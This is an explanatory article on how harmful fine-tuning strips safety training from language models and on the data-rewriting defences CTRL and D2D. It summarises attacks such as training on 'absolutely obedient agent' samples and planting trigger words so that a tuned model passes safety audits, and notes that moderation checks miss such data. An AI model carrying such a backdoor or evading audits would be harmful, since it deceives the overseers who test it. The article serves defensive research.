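# Training data as a defence against harmful fine-tuning of language models

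## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety, and what would count as immunizing it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help building a weapon. Fine-tuning, or customization, is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to one task or one customer. It can also remove the model's tendency to refuse. Harmful fine-tuning uses data that contains harmful samples, which either pair a dangerous request with a compliant answer or instruct the model to obey everything. Some defences use data curation, in which the developer selects, rewrites, adds or removes training text beforehand so that harmful samples do less damage later. How much this helps depends a good deal on who does the fine-tuning and how long they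 are willing to continue.

### How a model learns to refuse, and unlearns it

A chat model is trained in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that most of a model's core knowledge comes from this stage, and it is hard to remove afterwards. In safety training, the developer then trains the model on safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals or other safe answers, and often adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the kind of answer human raters prefer. The resulting model still knows a great deal about dangerous subjects but declines to talk about them. The last stage is customization, which is often done by someone other than the developer.

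OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes a training sample as a prompt paired with the answer the customer wants. The training software computes the loss, −log p(answer | prompt), which is higher the less likely the model is to produce that answer. The loss is summed over the answer's tokens. A token to which the model gave a 1% chance adds about 4.6, and a token at 50% adds about 0.7. A gradient step then adjusts all the network's parameters at once, each by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. One step usually covers a batch of several samples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. The procedure doesn't distinguish good answers from harmful ones, so if a sample pairs a request for malware with an answer that complies, the step makes that answer more likely.

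Fine-tuning on as few as 10 harmful samples can undo much of a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's commercial GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's freely downloadable Llama-2-7b-Chat for five epochs each on 10 such samples. GPT-4 then graded each model's answers to 330 prohibited requests. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. With 100 samples, Llama-2 reached 80.0%. The 10-sample job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama-2, all ten samples fitted into one batch, so the attack took five gradient steps. The test requests did not overlap with the training samples, so the models had learned to comply more generally and had not just memorized ten answers.

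Samples that look harmless can also weaken a model's safety. Qi and colleagues wrote another 10 in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests, such as writing something funny about cats. After ten epochs, the share of prohibited requests to which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst grade of answer was 87.3% when the test prompts used the new name. Fine-tuning on ordinary task data also raised that share. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Higher learning rates (bigger steps) and smaller batches generally led to larger increases.

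OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but fine-tuning can still make other models harmful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences built in, and tried 40 configurations for each pairing of model and attack. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing the harmful content was, and excluded any attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and benign fine-tuning still raised harmfulness. Larger models were also vulnerable. In a smaller trial, fine-tuning on 64 harmful samples brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93. All these models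 are open-weight, so the results apply less directly to a model behind a provider's own checks.

### Two attackers

With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads a dataset, and the provider keeps the weights (the model's parameters), runs the training and serves the finished model. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, they could control only one training setting, the number of epochs.

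This lets the provider intervene at several points. Microsoft automatically screens the training data and fails the job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, then tests the tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks* page. A provider can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data, or filter requests and answers once the model is in use.

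A determined customer can get around a fair number of these checks. In 2023 OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of the 100 openly harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues tried on it. A GPT-4 grader flagged all 100, but none of the tools they tried flagged the "obedient agent" data. To show how a fine-tuned model could pass a safety audit, they added three trigger words to each of 100 harmful samples and mixed in 100 safety examples without the trigger. The resulting GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of only 4.2% on the standard test, but 63.3% when the trigger words were present. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes the same two problems: datasets that appear innocent, and models that behave well until someone supplies the trigger. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to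 those of open ones.

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model faces none of these controls. They can switch off any filter that came with it, choose their own training method, train for as long as they can pay for, and pass the result on. The developer cannot recall the copies. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A developer therefore has to judge a release by what others could turn it into. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this position, recommending that developers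 plan for a whole distribution of modified variants and treat the worst case under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary test. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes a similar test by OpenAI, whose researchers fine-tuned the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

The available defences depend on which of the two attackers the developer faces. A defence that acts during fine-tuning, or repairs the model afterwards, needs someone trustworthy to control the run. Hossain and colleagues observe that when the weights are open, the only protection left is what the developer built into the model before release. Protective training text is attractive for this reason, since its effect is in the weights and there is no separate part to switch off.

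### What would count as immunization

Immunization is any change a developer makes to a model before release so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or requires more resources. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for it: resistance, stability, generalization and trainability. The paper assumes an attacker who has plenty of harmful data but too little compute to train a comparable model from scratch.

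Resistance is the core of the thing. Write h(t) for the model's harmfulness after t gradient steps of harmful fine-tuning, on whatever measure the defender has chosen, and φ for the highest level the defender will accept. Resistance then has a strong and a weak form:

- Strong resistance: h(t) ≤ φ for every t, however large.
- Weak resistance: h(t) ≤ φ for every t up to a budget B, which the defender tries to make as large as possible.

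Some invented figures make the difference concrete. Suppose φ is 5%, and a tester measures three models as the attack goes on.

| Gradient steps | No defence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 60% | 3% |

On these readings, Model A has weak resistance for a budget of 100 steps but not for 1,000. Model B stays under the threshold throughout, but that doesn't establish strong resistance, because nobody has tested more than 1,000 steps or a higher learning rate. Experiments can only support claims of weak resistance. For strong resistance, Rosati and colleagues look to mathematical guarantees, or to cryptographic schemes that prevent unauthorized changes to the weights. In practice, resistance usually only delays an attack, and how much the delay helps depends on how much the attacker can spend. For example,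 if an attack costs twenty cents, a defence that makes it a hundred times more expensive raises the cost to twenty dollars.

The choice of the threshold φ matters as much as the budget. Rosati and colleagues propose setting it to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. They also mention a looser standard, under which the defended model need only end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack, but they don't think meeting it should count as a defence. If an attack raises a defended model's harmfulness from 1% to 40%, and an undefended model's to 80%, the defence fails their proposed condition even though it halves the harmfulness after the attack.

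Stability means that the immunized model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original did. Without this condition, a ruined model could count as immunized. Hossain and colleagues found that the released version of TAR, a defence that rehearses attacks during training, came close to this. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on a general knowledge test, while the unprotected model scored about 0.45. Stability also requires that the change not weaken the model in other ways, such as by making it more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals without any training.

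The generalization condition exists because the defender will almost never have the attacker's data. A defence built on one set of harmful samples has to work against samples it has not seen, at least from the same domain and preferably from others. A tester can check this by leaving a category such as animal abuse out of the defence and then attacking with that category. Rosati and colleagues consider it an open question how much protection anyone can realistically expect across very different kinds of harm.

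Trainability means that honest customers can still fine-tune the model on harmless tasks in roughly the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But fine-tuning is so useful that if the defence blocked it entirely, people with no bad intentions would have a reason to break the defence, and some presumably would.

How demanding these conditions are depends on the attack used to test them. Rosati and colleagues want testers to try learning rates ranging from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, to use as many samples and epochs as they can, and to design attacks with full knowledge of the defence.

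### Three measures of safety, and why they do not line up

Papers on the subject mostly report one of three figures:

- Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Lower is safer.
- Safety rate is the share that it answers safely. Higher is safer.
- Harmful score is the share of the model's answers to harmful test requests that a classifier (a separate program that sorts text) labels unsafe. Lower is safer.

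If a model gets 100 harmful requests and a grader finds 30 of its answers harmful and the rest safe, the attack success rate is 30% and the safety rate is 70%. A classifier might label only 22 of those answers unsafe, giving the same model a harmful score of 22%.

One figure can therefore be converted into another only within a single test. Papers differ in the requests they use, the graders, and the point at which an answer counts as harmful. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s in their harmfulness rate. (Their average grade is also called the "harmfulness score", which is different from the harmful score defined above.) Hossain and colleagues averaged grades between 0 and 1, which gives a half-harmful answer half a point, so their 0.76 is not equivalent to a 76% attack success rate.

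The choice of grader alone can change a result substantially. Under one set of malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 with a general-purpose language model as grader and 0.62 with a smaller model trained for grading. The choice of questions also matters. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.54 between the rise in their own score and the rise on the test that Qi and colleagues had built. Results also vary somewhat when the same procedure is repeated. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) made to measure how much a safety score depends on incidental choices such as the random seed.

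A low attack success rate can also come from a broken model that produces gibberish instead of harmful answers. A high rate can come from a damaged model too. When Hossain and colleagues let their attacks maximize harmfulness regardless of the effect on other abilities, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the general knowledge test. It would comply with dangerous requests, but its help was probably not very useful. Papers should therefore report ordinary ability alongside safety, and the most reliable comparison is between a defended and an undefended model under the same attack in the same paper.

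### Where the text can be changed

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes training data curation as a way to make open-weight models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Developers can attempt this at more than one stage.

The earliest stage is pretraining, where the developer can filter out documents on dangerous subjects or add text that models safe behaviour. What a model learns at this stage tends to persist. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that fine-tuning can often undo protections added later with little computing, while stringent filtering of the pretraining data often takes significantly more to undo. Mistakes made in pretraining are also the hardest to fix. Casper and colleagues warn that bad curation may come to light only at the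 end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again.

Safety training uses far less text, so changes to it take less compute to try. The developer can choose which safety examples to include, or rewrite them before training.

A provider can still change the customer's own dataset by removing suspicious samples or adding safe ones. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful samples mixed with 100 safety examples, the harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%, but the original model's rate was only 1.8%. A service can add safety examples to every job, but the user of an open-weight model decides whether to include them. A careful business might do so, but an attacker will not.

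## How can ordinary text be rewritten so that it protects a model?

Training a model on more safety examples can strengthen its refusals, but these examples are expensive to collect, scarce in specialized fields, and can differ in tone and style from the data a customer wants to use. One research group has tried using everyday questions and answers instead, most of them unrelated to safety, after having a language model rewrite the answers. *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called CTRL in May 2024. *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group, introduced a follow-up method called D2D. It was first posted in October 2024 and published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025.

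CTRL and D2D both leave the question unchanged and rewrite only the answer. The result is an ordinary training pair, so the developer can train on it in the usual way. Both methods also select rewrites by perplexity, but CTRL keeps those with the lowest perplexity and D2D keeps those with the highest.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the formula is:

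perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token i given the tokens before it, and Σ sums the logarithms over the whole text. Perplexity is therefore the exponential of the average fine-tuning loss per token.

If a model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.83. Roughly, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 100%.

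A single unlikely token can change the perplexity of a short text a lot. If the last token in the example had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the perplexity would be about 6.3. Perplexity also depends on the model as much as on the text, so the same answer can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another. Fine-tuning a model therefore changes the perplexity of all text under that model, which matters for the disagreement between CTRL and D2D.

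### The rewriting loop

Both methods use the same basic procedure:

1. Take an everyday question and its answer from a public dataset. Both papers draw on Alpaca, a similar set called Dolly, and BeaverTails, a set that mixes ordinary questions with dangerous ones.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer many times under different settings.
3. Score each rewrite for quality and discard any that are much worse than the original.
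4. Rank the remaining rewrites by perplexity and keep three.
5. Rewrite those three in the same way, and stop after five rounds.

This is a beam search, which keeps only a few of the best candidates after each round. Without the cut to three, the number of texts would multiply with every round.

The two settings in step 2, temperature and top-p, control how the rewriting model picks each next token. Temperature, T, replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, but a temperature of 0.5 raises the likelier token to about 94%, which makes the output more predictable. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold. If four tokens have probabilities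 of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a threshold of 0.75 leaves only the top two.

CTRL tries five values of each setting, from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes 25 combinations. D2D tries four values, from 0.25 to 1.0, which makes 16. Liu and colleagues tested individual answers with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that perplexity did not steadily rise or fall as they changed the settings. Because lowering the temperature did not reliably lower perplexity, they try every combination and measure the results.

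If each text gets one rewrite per combination, CTRL produces 325 rewrites for a single training sample, with 25 in the first round and 75 in each of the next four. D2D produces 208 by the same count. D2D by default rewrites 5% of the fine-tuning dataset, so a dataset of 10,000 samples would need about 104,000 rewrites, each of which then has to be scored. Liu and colleagues describe D2D as free of overhead because the developer does this work in advance and the training run gets no longer. That is fair as far as training goes, but the rewriting still takes compute.

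Five rounds seem to be about enough. In a check on 100 everyday texts, CTRL lowered perplexity within five rounds while readability and helpfulness held steady or improved. With D2D, rounds after the fifth brought almost no gain in safety.

### CTRL's quality checks

CTRL prompts the model to revise the answer so that it presents an alternative perspective. The prompt doesn't mention safety. CTRL then gives each rewrite one score for readability and another for helpfulness. Some check on quality is necessary because writing something bland or repetitive is an easy way to lower perplexity.

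The readability score compares the grammar of a rewritten sentence with that of real English. A program labels each word with its part of speech, so that "The old dog sleeps" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. It also labels the more than 50,000 sentences of the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English text. It then finds the corpus sentence that shares the longest sequence of labels with the rewrite, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. The score is the length of that match divided by the length of the rewritten sentence. A 20-word sentence whose best match covers 17 words scores 0.85.

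This test is fairly lenient. It measures only grammar, so "The old theorem sleeps" gets the same score as the sentence about the dog. The matching labels can also have gaps between them, so a short sentence with a strange word order may still match labels within a long one.

The helpfulness score does more to protect the content. It is the average of four ratings from 0 to 5:

- relevance to the question
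- clarity
- comprehensiveness
- usefulness of the knowledge in the answer

None of the four directly asks whether the answer is true, so a fluent rewrite that introduces a factual error could probably get through.

CTRL's cut-off for discarding rewrites isn't entirely clear. Liu and colleagues write that they remove rewrites whose readability or helpfulness is "lower than 10% of the original value". Taken literally, this would keep almost every rewrite, since a score could fall from 4.0 to 0.4 and still pass. They may well have meant a drop of more than 10%, the rule they later stated for D2D.

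### D2D's safety phrases

Unlike CTRL, D2D uses a stock of more than 500 words and phrases about safety. To build it, Liu and colleagues gathered over 300 papers on subjects such as privacy, fairness and transparency from the previous three years of leading AI and security conferences. They extracted safety-related terms with GraphRAG, a tool that uses a language model to map the concepts in a large collection of documents. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to remove terms about attacks, such as "trojaning". The remaining phrases include "evidence-based", "ethical obligations" and "reliable sources".

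GPT-4o also does the rewriting. Its prompt contains the question, the current answer and the phrases, along with four instructions: keep the original information, work in some of the phrases, add new ideas or approaches, and make the result informative and responsible. The aim is to give an everyday answer what Liu and colleagues call a "safety implication". They define this as a property of a text with three components:

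- safety-related wording, such as "ethical use" or "secure systems"
- a tone that promotes responsibility and fits safety norms
- a meaning that discourages harmful intent and encourages safe behaviour

One example is the question "How can AI be utilized?" A plain answer would list uses such as automating customer service and analysing data. One rewritten answer opens with "Here is a helpful, responsible, and respectful response" and explains that using AI safely leads to secure and efficient systems that benefit people. In another version, GPT-4o keeps the list of uses but adds a section on ethical and responsible use, with advice about unbiased data. The question is harmless, and neither answer refuses it. Training on many such answers is meant to give a model a general habit of responsibility that carries over to dangerous requests.

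D2D uses a helpfulness score instead of a readability check. GPT-4o rates each rewrite from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities that CTRL uses, and D2D keeps the rewrite only if its average is at least 90% of the original answer's. Comparing every round with the original answer, rather than with the previous round, is sensible because a 10% loss in each of five rounds could reduce helpfulness by about 41%.

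The helpfulness check matters more here than in CTRL, because the easiest way to raise perplexity is to write gibberish. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three rewrites of one answer. The first is readable and has a perplexity of 3.1. The second is full of random symbols and has a perplexity of 60.3, but its helpfulness is only 1. The search continues with the third, which is readable and has a perplexity of 7.8. When they tested the method without the check, the rewritten texts became disorganized, and models trained on them gave nearly useless answers.

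However, D2D does not measure the safety implication itself. Its prompt includes an instruction to add safety phrases, but it ranks rewrites only by perplexity and filters them only by helpfulness. A rewrite with no safety phrases therefore ranks above one with five well-chosen phrases if its perplexity is higher.

### Lowest or highest?

An invented example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose the original answer scores 4.0 for helpfulness, and the rewriting model produces three candidates. For simplicity, assume all three are readable enough to pass CTRL's other check, both methods measure perplexity with the same model, and each method keeps only its top choice instead of three.

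| Candidate | Perplexity | Helpfulness | CTRL | D2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | 2.1 | 4.1 | Keeps | Drops |
| Unusual rewrite | 6.0 | 3.8 | Drops | Keeps |
| Muddled rewrite | 9.5 | 2.0 | Drops | Drops |

D2D's threshold is 90% of 4.0, or 3.6. The muddled rewrite scores below it, so D2D selects the unusual rewrite, which has the higher perplexity of the remaining two. CTRL selects the plain rewrite because it has the lowest perplexity. It would reject the muddled rewrite under either reading of its cut-off, since that rewrite has the highest perplexity of the three.

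CTRL uses low-perplexity text because of how Llama-3-8B scored different kinds of answers. Liu and colleagues found that, with its safety training intact, the model assigned lower perplexity to safe answers to dangerous questions than to everyday or harmful answers. This is to be expected, since safety training makes safe answers more probable. Liu and colleagues reasoned that everyday text with low perplexity could stand in for real safety examples and reinforce the model's existing tendency to give harmless answers.

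This reasoning has a gap. Safe answers may have low perplexity for such a model, but low-perplexity text isn't necessarily safe or useful for teaching safety. A recipe for tomato soup, for example, can be very predictable and have nothing to do with safety. Liu and colleagues concede that low-perplexity texts "do not always perform 'safely'", and they rely on experimental evidence instead. In their experiments, CTRL lowered the success rate of later attacks.

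Within five months, the method had switched to keeping the rewrites with the highest perplexity. *Buckle Up* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the D2D work that still used the name CTRL, has the fullest explanation of the change. The group measured perplexity in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, before and after fine-tuning them on harmful samples. In the intact models, safe answers again had the lowest perplexity and harmful answers the highest. After the harmful fine-tuning, the order was reversed.

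Safe text for a compromised model is therefore text that is unfamiliar to it. Liu and colleagues treat high perplexity as a sign that a text contains information new to the model. They argue that if everyday answers contain safety phrases and have high perplexity for a compromised model, training on them will teach the model the safety content as new knowledge. The two methods don't disagree about the facts, because CTRL's argument concerns a healthy model whose habits need reinforcing and the argument in *Buckle Up* concerns a damaged model that needs to learn something it has lost.

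Selecting surprising text makes reasonable sense as a way to repair a model after an attack, but it is harder to apply to immunization, where the model hasn't been attacked yet. For an intact model, safe answers are the least surprising text, so selecting for surprise doesn't obviously select for safety. High perplexity may even be a warning sign. *Buckle Up* itself includes a rival defence that deletes the most surprising samples from a customer's dataset, on the grounds that harmful text tends to have high perplexity for an intact model.

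The published D2D paper mostly leaves out the argument about compromised models. Liu and colleagues instead rely on the more general idea that high perplexity indicates new knowledge, and they measure perplexity with whichever model the developer wants to protect. As support, they report that after they applied D2D to compromised models, the perplexity of safe answers fell and that of harmful answers rose. This fits their account, but almost any successful defence would have the same effect, because a model that has gone back to giving safe answers must be assigning them a higher probability than before.

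Research on ordinary fine-tuning gives some idea of how each choice affects a model. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on programming problems and tested it on other tasks, such as mathematics and science questions. When they used the dataset's own solutions, which had an average perplexity of 4.83, the model's scores on the other tasks fell by about 35% on average. When they used correct solutions that the model had written itself, which had an average perplexity of 1.16, those scores rose by about 3%. Even with the original solutions, the drop in scores almost disappeared when they skipped every token with a perplexity above 2.5 during training. They attribute this to smaller changes in the model's weights.

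These results have mixed implications for CTRL. If low-perplexity text changes a model very little, training on it should leave existing refusals mostly in place, but it also seems unlikely to make the model more resistant to a later attack. High-perplexity text can change the model more, which helps if the change is towards safety but also risks damaging other abilities. However, Wu and colleagues' main experiments concern forgetting of general skills and don't test whether a model resists harmful samples afterwards.

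The same experiments suggest that rewriting may lower perplexity even before any selection. When Llama 3 only rephrased the programming solutions in its own style, their average perplexity fell from 4.83 to 1.69. This tendency would help CTRL's search and hinder D2D's. The effect may be weaker for D2D, because its rewrites come from GPT-4o rather than from the model that will train on them.

It remains unclear how much D2D's protection depends on choosing rewrites with higher perplexity. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, removing the safety phrases lowered safety the most. Without them, the safety rate of Llama-3-8B under one attack was 52.6%, compared with 99.2% for the full method. They also tested the method without the varied sampling settings and without the helpfulness check, but they never removed or reversed the perplexity ranking. Running more rounds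 doesn't isolate the ranking's effect either, because each round raises perplexity and also gives GPT-4o another chance to insert safety phrases. A more direct test would keep the phrases and the helpfulness check, and compare models trained on the highest-perplexity rewrites, the lowest-perplexity rewrites and a random selection. If all three models resisted attacks equally well, the protection would come from the safety phrases rather than the ranking, and the developer could skip most of the search.

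## How much protection did rewritten text give before an attack?

CTRL and D2D have both been tested as immunization in the strict sense, in which a model trains on the rewritten text before it trains on any harmful samples. Each method prevented much of the damage, but neither kept a model close to its original level of safety. The two tests involved rather different attackers.

### CTRL against a small, purely harmful dataset

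To test CTRL, Liu and colleagues collected 2,000 everyday questions and answers in equal parts from Alpaca, BeaverTails and Dolly, and rewrote 25% of them. They then trained four open-weight chat models on the dataset. This was an extra round of fine-tuning, since the models had already gone through pretraining and safety training, though Liu and colleagues call it pre-training.

The simulated attacker then fine-tuned each model for ten epochs on harmful samples alone. One attack used 50 explicitly harmful samples, and the other used 10 samples of the "absolutely obedient agent" kind that Qi and colleagues had devised. Liu and colleagues measured the attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

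| Model | 50 harmful samples, without CTRL | 50 harmful samples, with CTRL | 10 obedience samples, without CTRL | 10 obedience samples, with CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.2% | 43.1% | 78.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 97.9% | 56.3% | 94.2% | 43.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 63.7% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 100% | 83.5% | 100% | 71.5% |

CTRL more than halved the success of both attacks on Llama-3-8B, but it did much less for ChatGLM-6B. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to that model's smaller size and greater fragility. ChatGLM-6B may also have started with weaker safety training. CTRL is supposed to reinforce a model's existing tendency to refuse, so it would help less if that tendency was weak.

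Rosati and colleagues proposed that an immunized model should be no more harmful after an attack than it was before. These results don't meet that standard. The protected Llama-3-8B complied with 43.1% of openly harmful requests after the attack, while safety-trained models normally comply with very few. CTRL meets only the looser standard of leaving the model less harmful than an undefended one.

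The attack was also short. Ten epochs on 50 samples in batches of two take 250 gradient steps, and the obedience attack took only 50 steps. According to the settings Liu and colleagues list, the protective training ran for 50 epochs on at least 2,000 samples in batches of ten, or at least 10,000 steps. The attacker undid much of the protection with about a fortieth as many steps, each on a smaller batch.

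It is also unclear how long the protection lasted during those 250 steps. Liu and colleagues report the models' harmfulness only at the end of the attack, so we can't work out how many steps CTRL weakly resists. They also varied the number of harmful samples and found that larger numbers tended to overwhelm CTRL's protection. A few hundred harmful samples would not be hard to find, since public research datasets contain thousands.

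The CTRL paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a 71% reduction in attack success, from a different test. Liu and colleagues mixed harmful and curated text into the same dataset, each in an amount equal to 5% of it, and trained the model on everything together. Attack success on Llama-3-8B fell from 81.5% to 23.5%, a drop of 58 percentage points, or 71% of the starting value. When the 50 harmful samples came later, the reduction calculated in the same way was 55% for Llama-3-8B and 16.5% for ChatGLM-6B, even with five times as large a share of curated text.

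### D2D against a contaminated dataset

The D2D test has a weaker attacker, who slips harmful samples into someone else's data. Liu and colleagues consider a business that collects training text from many contributors, one of whom is malicious. The business controls the training run and does not want to make the model harmful.

In the published version, Liu and colleagues used a customization dataset of 10,000 everyday samples and set the harmful share at 10%, or about 1,000 samples. They fine-tuned each model first on curated text alone, then on the contaminated dataset for 20 epochs. They then measured the model's safety rate on 2,500 dangerous requests. A higher score is better, unlike in the CTRL results.

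| Model | Harmful samples, undefended | Harmful samples, D2D beforehand | Obedience samples, undefended | D2D beforehand, obedience samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.2% | 44.6% | 21.8% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.2% | 43.6% | 23.6% | 47.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.7% | 35.3% | 13.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 39.7% | 16.3% | 42.4% |

D2D raised the safety rate by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model and the attack, but every model still gave safe answers to fewer than half of the dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "recency bias", in which a model's latest training influences it most. Consistent with this, D2D worked far better when they used it during or after customization.

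An attack success rate of 43.1% leaves about 57% of answers safe, but this doesn't show that CTRL did better, because the tests differ in the questions, the harmful data and the amount of protective training. CTRL's protective training was at least 40 times as long as the attack, while D2D's was probably much shorter than the contaminated run. D2D's took about a twentieth as many steps if both stages ran for the same number of epochs and the curated text made up 5% of the dataset. Most of the samples in the contaminated run were harmless, though.

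More harmful data weakened D2D too. In the October 2024 version, Liu and colleagues kept the curated text at 10% of the dataset and raised the harmful share from 2% to 20%, and the safety rate fell to about 21%. They don't say at which stage they added the curated text. It was probably before customization, since D2D protected the model much better at the other stages.

Another problem is that Liu and colleagues report different settings for the same D2D figures. In October 2024, they described using as much curated text as harmful text, which made up 10% of the dataset, and training in batches of 10. In the paper published in November 2025, they describe half as much curated text and batches of 16. Yet both versions give identical safety rates, to the tenth of a percentage point, for Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-7B, both undefended and with D2D used beforehand.

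New training runs with half the curated text would almost certainly have produced different numbers, so the group most likely reused its old results. If so, at least one description of the settings is wrong. The published paper also gives the curated share inconsistently, as 5% in the main text and 10% in the appendix. The gain on Llama-3-8B may therefore have taken either about 500 or about 1,000 rewritten answers.

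### Safe wording or surprising text?

Researchers can use an ablation to test whether D2D works because its text is surprising. In an ablation, they remove one part of a method and see how much worse it performs.

Liu and colleagues ran their ablations on the full defence, with curated text before, during and after customization. Under the attack with explicitly harmful samples, Llama-3-8B had these safety rates:

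| Version of the defence | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| Full D2D | 99.2% |
| Without varied sampling settings | 81.2% |
| Without the helpfulness check | 68.7% |
| Without the safety phrases | 52.6% |
| No defence | 15.2% |

Removing the safety phrases erased 47 percentage points of D2D's 84-point gain. The result under the obedience attack was similar, falling from 100% to 55.1%. This suggests that much of the protection comes from safe wording. The phrases' effect may be even larger than measured, because GPT-4o is usually also prompted to give a "responsible" answer. If that instruction stayed in the prompt during the ablation, some safe wording would have got into the rewrites anyway.

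The ablation figures for other models are less dependable. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that, without the phrases, safety rates were 57.9% for Llama-2-13B, 44.3% for Vicuna-13B and 38.3% for Mistral-7B. The published paper leaves out Llama-2-13B, but its 57.9% appears under Vicuna-13B, and Vicuna-13B's 44.3% appears under Mistral-7B. The same shift affects the other ablations. It looks as though someone deleted the wrong column of numbers when removing a model from the table. Only the Llama-3-8B figures are the same in both versions.

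The version without the helpfulness check also tests whether perplexity explains the protection, because it selects text only for high perplexity and so favours gibberish. If high perplexity were what taught the model safety, this version should have done at least as well as the full method, but its safety rate was about 30 points lower, at 68.7%. Even that figure probably overstates its safety, since a garbled answer isn't harmful. The lack of any safety message in gibberish could explain the lower rate, but then perplexity at most adds to the effect of the wording.

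The experiment without varied sampling comes closest to testing the perplexity ranking. According to the October 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4o then writes only as many candidates as go on to the next round. If this is literally true, the ranking eliminates none of them. Llama-3-8B still reached 81.2%, so the whole search through different settings, including the ranking, seems to add about 18 points at most, while the phrases add more than twice as much.

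### Why might opposite choices both work?

CTRL doesn't use safety phrases, so they can't explain its results. Its perplexity ranking is also the reverse of D2D's. If both methods protect a model, the reason may be something they have in common.

One possible explanation is that rewritten text carries over the caution of the model that wrote it. GPT-4o, which writes D2D's answers, has had extensive safety training, and a smaller model trained on its text may pick up its careful tone. In CTRL, the model being protected apparently does the rewriting itself, but Llama-3-8B is also safety-trained, so its rewrites may still be more cautious than the human-written answers in a dataset such as Dolly. This would fit the poor result for ChatGLM-6B if that model writes less careful answers.

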